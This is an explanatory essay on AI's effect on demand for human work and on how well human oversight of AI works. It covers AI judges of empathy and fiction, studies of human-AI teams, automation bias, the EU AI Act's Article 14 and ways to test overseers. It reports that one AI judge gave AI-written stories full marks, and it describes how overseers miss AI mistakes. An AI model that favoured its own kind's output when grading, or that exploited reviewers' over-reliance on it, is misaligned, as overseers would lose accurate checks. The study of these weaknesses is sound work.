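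In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of what the customer is buying. He compares this with the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, and people spent the savings on other things. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between industries to rising incomes.

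Rich households spend more on work that involves people. In 2022, the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. This is only limited evidence that they prefer human workers, because few schools or restaurants have a fully automated rival. Parents who pay for a tutor may just want their child to pass an exam. Starbucks is a better test, since machines can make coffee. According to Imas, it cut staff and automated more, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

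Part of the appeal of human work may be that machines can't make endless copies of it. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-made art.

Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep labour's share high. He supposes that people's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human work, L:

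satisfaction = 10 · (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a simple model, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only one. The amount of machine-made goods (K) can keep growing, but each extra unit adds less satisfaction. If prices reflect what one more unit adds, people spend K · 10e^(−K) on machine-made goods for every L · e^(−L) they spend on human work, where L is the amount of human work. With L fixed at 1, human work's share of spending rises from 12% when K is 2 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

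Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because companies keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people bought cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other drinks appeared.

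Human company also takes up the customer's time. If AI offers wonderful ways to spend an evening, a person might turn down a mediocre concert even if the ticket were free. In the example, a client who has something better to do than attend a care session won't pay $40.50 for one.

Imas concedes that labour's share of income may fall, but claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He points out that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. Trammell instead cites arts, entertainment and recreation, which make up only 1.1% of American GDP. Wages in that sector make up less than 0.6% of GDP.

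Neither figure measures the demand accurately. The smaller one leaves out nurses and teachers, while the larger one includes many people who have their jobs because machines can't yet do them. To measure it, researchers would have to ask customers to choose between human and automated versions of the same service at different prices. Imas says on Patel's podcast that nobody has collected such data. The experiments in which people chose between human and AI empathy come close, but participants gave up time at most, not money.

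### Jobs for most people or for a few stars?

Chess shows that people can keep caring about human work long after machines can do it better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet Susskind notes that in 2022 the game was more popular than at any time since 1972. But millions of fans can watch the same few grandmasters, so this popularity creates few well-paid jobs. Trammell describes a future in which labour keeps a noticeable share of income only because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's share shrinks.

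Care spreads money among more workers than recordings and broadcasts do, because a carer can look after only a few people at once. Suppose ten million people each spend $100 a year on human work. If they all spend it on recordings and broadcasts by ten stars, each star gets $100 million. If they spend it on individual care at $50 an hour, they pay for 20 million hours, enough work for 12,500 carers who each spend 1,600 hours a year with clients.

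It would be hard to employ everybody in individual care, though. If all 160 million or so American workers gave one-to-one care for 30 hours a week, each of the country's roughly 340 million people would have to receive 14 hours a week. Small children and frail elderly people need more than that, but most adults would probably find it exhausting. If only a quarter of the workforce did this work, each person would receive three and a half hours a week, which is easier to imagine if people could afford it.

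Comparative advantage and customers' preference for humans protect different workers. Comparative advantage helps people whose work takes a lot of computing or machinery to replace, such as roofers, whether or not customers care who does it. A preference for humans helps people whose customers know who is doing the work and would mind a change, such as therapists with long-standing clients or singers on stage. Someone who designs logos for strangers may have neither protection, even if the designs are original.

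## What does the evidence mean for people who oversee AI systems?

Human oversight is a person's duty and power to check, correct or stop what an AI system does. People often say this work will remain when machines do most other things, because they expect a human overseer to bring judgement, empathy and a sense of what others intend.

Overseeing an AI system has three parts: judging whether its work is good, noticing when the system or a person is misleading you, and answering for the decision. The evidence that people are better than AI at the first two is weak. When an AI is better than people at a task, adding a human checker has usually made the results worse than the AI's own, and people often accept an AI's mistakes. A person can answer for a decision without being more skilled than the AI, but holding them responsible is fair only if they could have prevented the mistake.

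### Judging empathy and writing

Suppose a helpline uses a language model to draft replies and a supervisor to check them. The supervisor has to recognise a good reply, and models may be able to do that too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, hundreds of online workers and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the conversations on 21 questions, such as how much the supporter encouraged the other person to say more.

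There is no answer key for empathy, so the researchers measured how well raters agreed:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared gap between two raters' scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. If that average is 0.42 and chance would produce 1.00, agreement is 0.58. The median agreement was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts. The online workers were less reliable.

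This doesn't make Gemini a better judge than an expert. The researchers compared the experts with each other in pairs, but compared Gemini with the median of all three experts' ratings. The median is easier to agree with because it smooths out individual quirks.

Experts agreed well about what was visible in the text, such as whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77). They agreed much less about whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29), and the models had trouble with similar judgments. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that AI judges "are only as reliable as the framework is". A framework can also reward flattery. Several of the 21 questions are about whether a reply would make somebody feel validated or accepted, and "You did everything right" could score well on those. In Northwestern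 University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Groh says models still need to learn from experts when to confront people.

AI did much worse as a judge of fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human and AI ratings of 100 short stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 115 human readers, who didn't know the source, gave the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities in the study and gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, originality and value. On the human stories, its ratings for surprise had almost no correlation with the readers' (0.01).

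The human ratings are a shaky standard because each story got only about two. Most readers were also native Italian speakers, and those who chose the Italian version read the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made the human and AI stories more alike. But neither problem explains why the AI judge gave so many AI stories full marks.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Kumar and colleagues gave their models worked examples, while the model that judged the stories was older, openly available, and given only a short definition of each quality. More importantly, all the supporters in the 200 conversations were human, so that study couldn't show whether the models prefer AI-written comfort. A helpline that uses one model to check another would need to know this.

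### Judging right and wrong

Overseers also have to decide whether a system's advice is ethical. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of style and had it write its own advice. People who compared the two without knowing the source chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. A small panel of clergy and academics who work on ethics chose it 55.5% of the time, though the panel's preference could be due to chance.

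People's acceptance of AI advice depended on whether they had seen it. In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% said they would rather get advice from a human. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the advice was truthfully labeled, and 46.3% did when it was unlabeled. Much of the initial reluctance therefore seems to come from low expectations of the AI's advice.

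Dillion and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a newer model in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in Scientific American that such dilemmas typically have no straightforward answer, which makes crowd ratings a doubtful measure. The ratings do show that readers find the advice convincing, but a persuasive model can also convince people when it is wrong.

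*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) made a more demanding comparison, using philosophers' lists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should consider. When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own lists, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B covered 81%, so either listing moral considerations is easy or the automated judge that compared the lists was lenient.

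Weighing the considerations is harder. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of how GPT-4o, an older model and 940 people rated 60 situations. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations.

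A model can point out a consideration that an overseer missed, but it can't settle a dispute between people who weigh the same considerations differently. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed a single answer to each case. A hospital whose ethicists disagree has to decide whose view to follow, and someone has to justify that choice to the patient.

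### Does a human checker improve the results?

A person whose judgment is worse than an AI's might still catch some of its mistakes. Researchers call it synergy when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for synergy in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

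The result depended on which was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
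| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no good way to choose which of the AI's answers to overrule.

Simple arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the overseer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the overseer spoils, then:

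accuracy with an overseer = a · (1 − s) + (1 − a) · c

Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 cases right. An overseer who corrects three of its five mistakes but wrongly overrules four of its 95 right answers leaves 94 correct, one fewer than before. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, the overseer raises accuracy only if the share of mistakes they correct is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the share of right answers they overrule. That threshold is about 2.7 times for an AI that is right 73% of the time, 19 times at 95%, and 99 times at 99%.

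The overseer could still be well worth having despite lowering accuracy, because some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, the three corrected mistakes might have been missed tumours, while the four wrongly overruled answers might only have led to unnecessary second scans.

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it in *AutoAnalysis* with generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. If performance follows bell curves, a person with AI would beat a person alone about 65 times in 100, but would beat the better of the person or the AI alone only about 40 times. The shortfall is less certain than the gain, because only 171 of the results included a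 test of the AI alone.

These averages include some successes. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o solved more problems than GPT-4o did alone. Those who worked well with it asked it questions, checked its answers for errors and relied on it to the right degree. Combinations in *AutoAnalysis* also tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that is only a correlation.

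Some of the disappointing results may be due to how researchers set up the experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and argues that most gave participants too little chance to learn. Somebody who never finds out which answers were right can't work out when to trust the AI. Many real overseers have the same problem. A recruiter who approves an AI's rejections never sees how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

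### Why people miss an AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

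| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm, since correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved without advice.

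Doctors don't always copy an AI. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors may have thought for themselves or made little use of the chatbot. People can also rely on AI too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an experiment in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

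A persuasive, likeable system may be harder to check than one that only produces a number. If an insurer's model recommends rejecting a claim and explains why in three courteous, well-organised paragraphs, a busy overseer may take the quality of the writing as a sign of the quality of the decision. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make AI advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

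The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people could correct an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. In the persuasion experiments, people seldom noticed false claims.

Being good at reading people's intentions is unlikely to help an overseer much if they see only text. Kumar and colleagues point out that intentions can't be observed in a transcript, and that even experts tend to disagree when a question requires them to guess someone's intentions. An overseer who opens the original documents or calls the claimant is much more likely to find out that something is wrong.

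Explanations can make automation bias worse. But according to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a model rejects an insurance claim because the policy excludes flood damage and cites the page, the overseer can look it up in a minute. The overseer has little to look up if the model rejects a job applicant for lacking enthusiasm. Having overseers decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but it gives up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

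### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. The AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to:

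- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that a separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to trained, competent staff with enough authority.

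Under Article 14, it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to step in; they don't have to approve every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" and so seems to require a person to take part in each one. Article 14 also doesn't require overseers to be better at the task than the system.

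These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment dated 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

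It is also unclear how well an overseer must perform for oversight to count as effective. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act's rule on automation bias because it asks providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but neglects design and working conditions as causes. Awareness may not help an overseer who has only 30 seconds to review each case.

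### Answering for a decision without being better at it

One argument for human oversight doesn't depend on the overseer's skill. A newspaper editor answers for a physics article they couldn't have written, and a hospital director answers for surgeons who operate far better than the director could. Both can be asked for reasons and can lose their jobs. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values that human oversight can promote. On this view, a person whose benefits have been cut is owed an explanation by someone with the authority to reverse the decision and something to lose if it was unjust. An AI system can't go to prison or lose a licence, so a responsible person would still be needed even if the system were right more often than any official.

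Two papers cited in *Humanwashing* (2026) set out the main objection to relying on human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight such policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look safe and let the agencies and companies behind those systems avoid responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system's reputation.

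The radiology experiment shows how unfair this could be. If most inexperienced radiologists would have accepted the same wrong suggestion, punishing one of them for accepting it does little to prevent the next mistake. Having a stake in the outcome gives people a reason to look carefully, but it doesn't give them the ability to recognise an error. It can even make them less willing to intervene, if they would be blamed alone for wrongly overruling the AI but could share the blame for wrongly agreeing with it.

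The objection is convincing about the person who approves outputs at the end of the process, but less so about whoever decided to use the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A head of radiology can meet that condition without reading scans better than the AI. They need to know how often it misses tumours and in which patients, and to have the power to withdraw it. It is then fair to ask them why they kept using it.

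Accountability supports fewer jobs than people might hope, because it requires a responsible person, and perhaps a company that can pay damages, but not a human reviewer for every output.

### Dividing up the work

People are still well suited to deciding what a system is for and which mistakes matter most. A school has to decide whether it is worse to miss a struggling pupil or to worry a family without cause, and a better model can't make that choice legitimate. People should also hear appeals, because somebody who challenges a decision often has facts that the system never had. Staff who know a patient or pupil may have such facts too.

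When there are thousands of outputs, reading every one is a poor use of people's time, so overseers need AI help. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, AI agents screened more than 15,000 papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages. A second agent, built on a different family of models, also reviewed a random sample. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors, so the second agent can't replace the human checks.

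An AI checker probably works best with narrow questions. Most models in the experiment with the hidden block could say what the director saw but didn't use that knowledge unprompted. A helpline might therefore ask its checker whether a draft reply mentions the caller's bereavement and whether it gives unsolicited advice, rather than whether the reply is good. People with trained taste still need to choose between two decent replies, or two good short stories, at least until AI judges stop favouring AI-written text.

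Human oversight is weakest when a reviewer approves an AI's work case by case and the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, though this form of oversight is easy to write into a policy.

### How to find out whether an overseer helps

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less frequent and less severe. To measure this, an organisation has to compare results with and without the overseer. It could randomly assign half of its cases to the AI alone and half to the AI with a reviewer, then count the mistakes in each half and assess how much harm they did. If acting on unreviewed answers would be too dangerous, the organisation can record the AI's answers and work out afterwards what would have happened if it had followed them.

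The share of mistakes an overseer catches is hard to measure when the AI makes few of them. If an AI is wrong in one case out of 100, then 1,000 cases contain about ten mistakes. An overseer who catches five of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. An organisation can get a better estimate by planting mistakes among the real cases. If the overseer catches 50 of 100 planted mistakes, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. But planted mistakes have to resemble the real ones, and they have to be rare, since people who see an error every few minutes are likely to stay more alert than those who see one a month.

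The organisation also needs to count the correct answers that the overseer wrongly rejected. An overseer who rejects half of all answers will catch many mistakes but also do a lot of damage by rejecting correct answers.

How often overseers change an AI's output reveals little by itself. In the Swedish trial of online therapy, the psychologist who reviewed the AI's drafts changed none of them. The drafts may all have been fine, or the psychologist may have stopped reading them closely. Adding a few deliberately bad drafts, and withdrawing them before they reached a patient, would have helped show which explanation was right.
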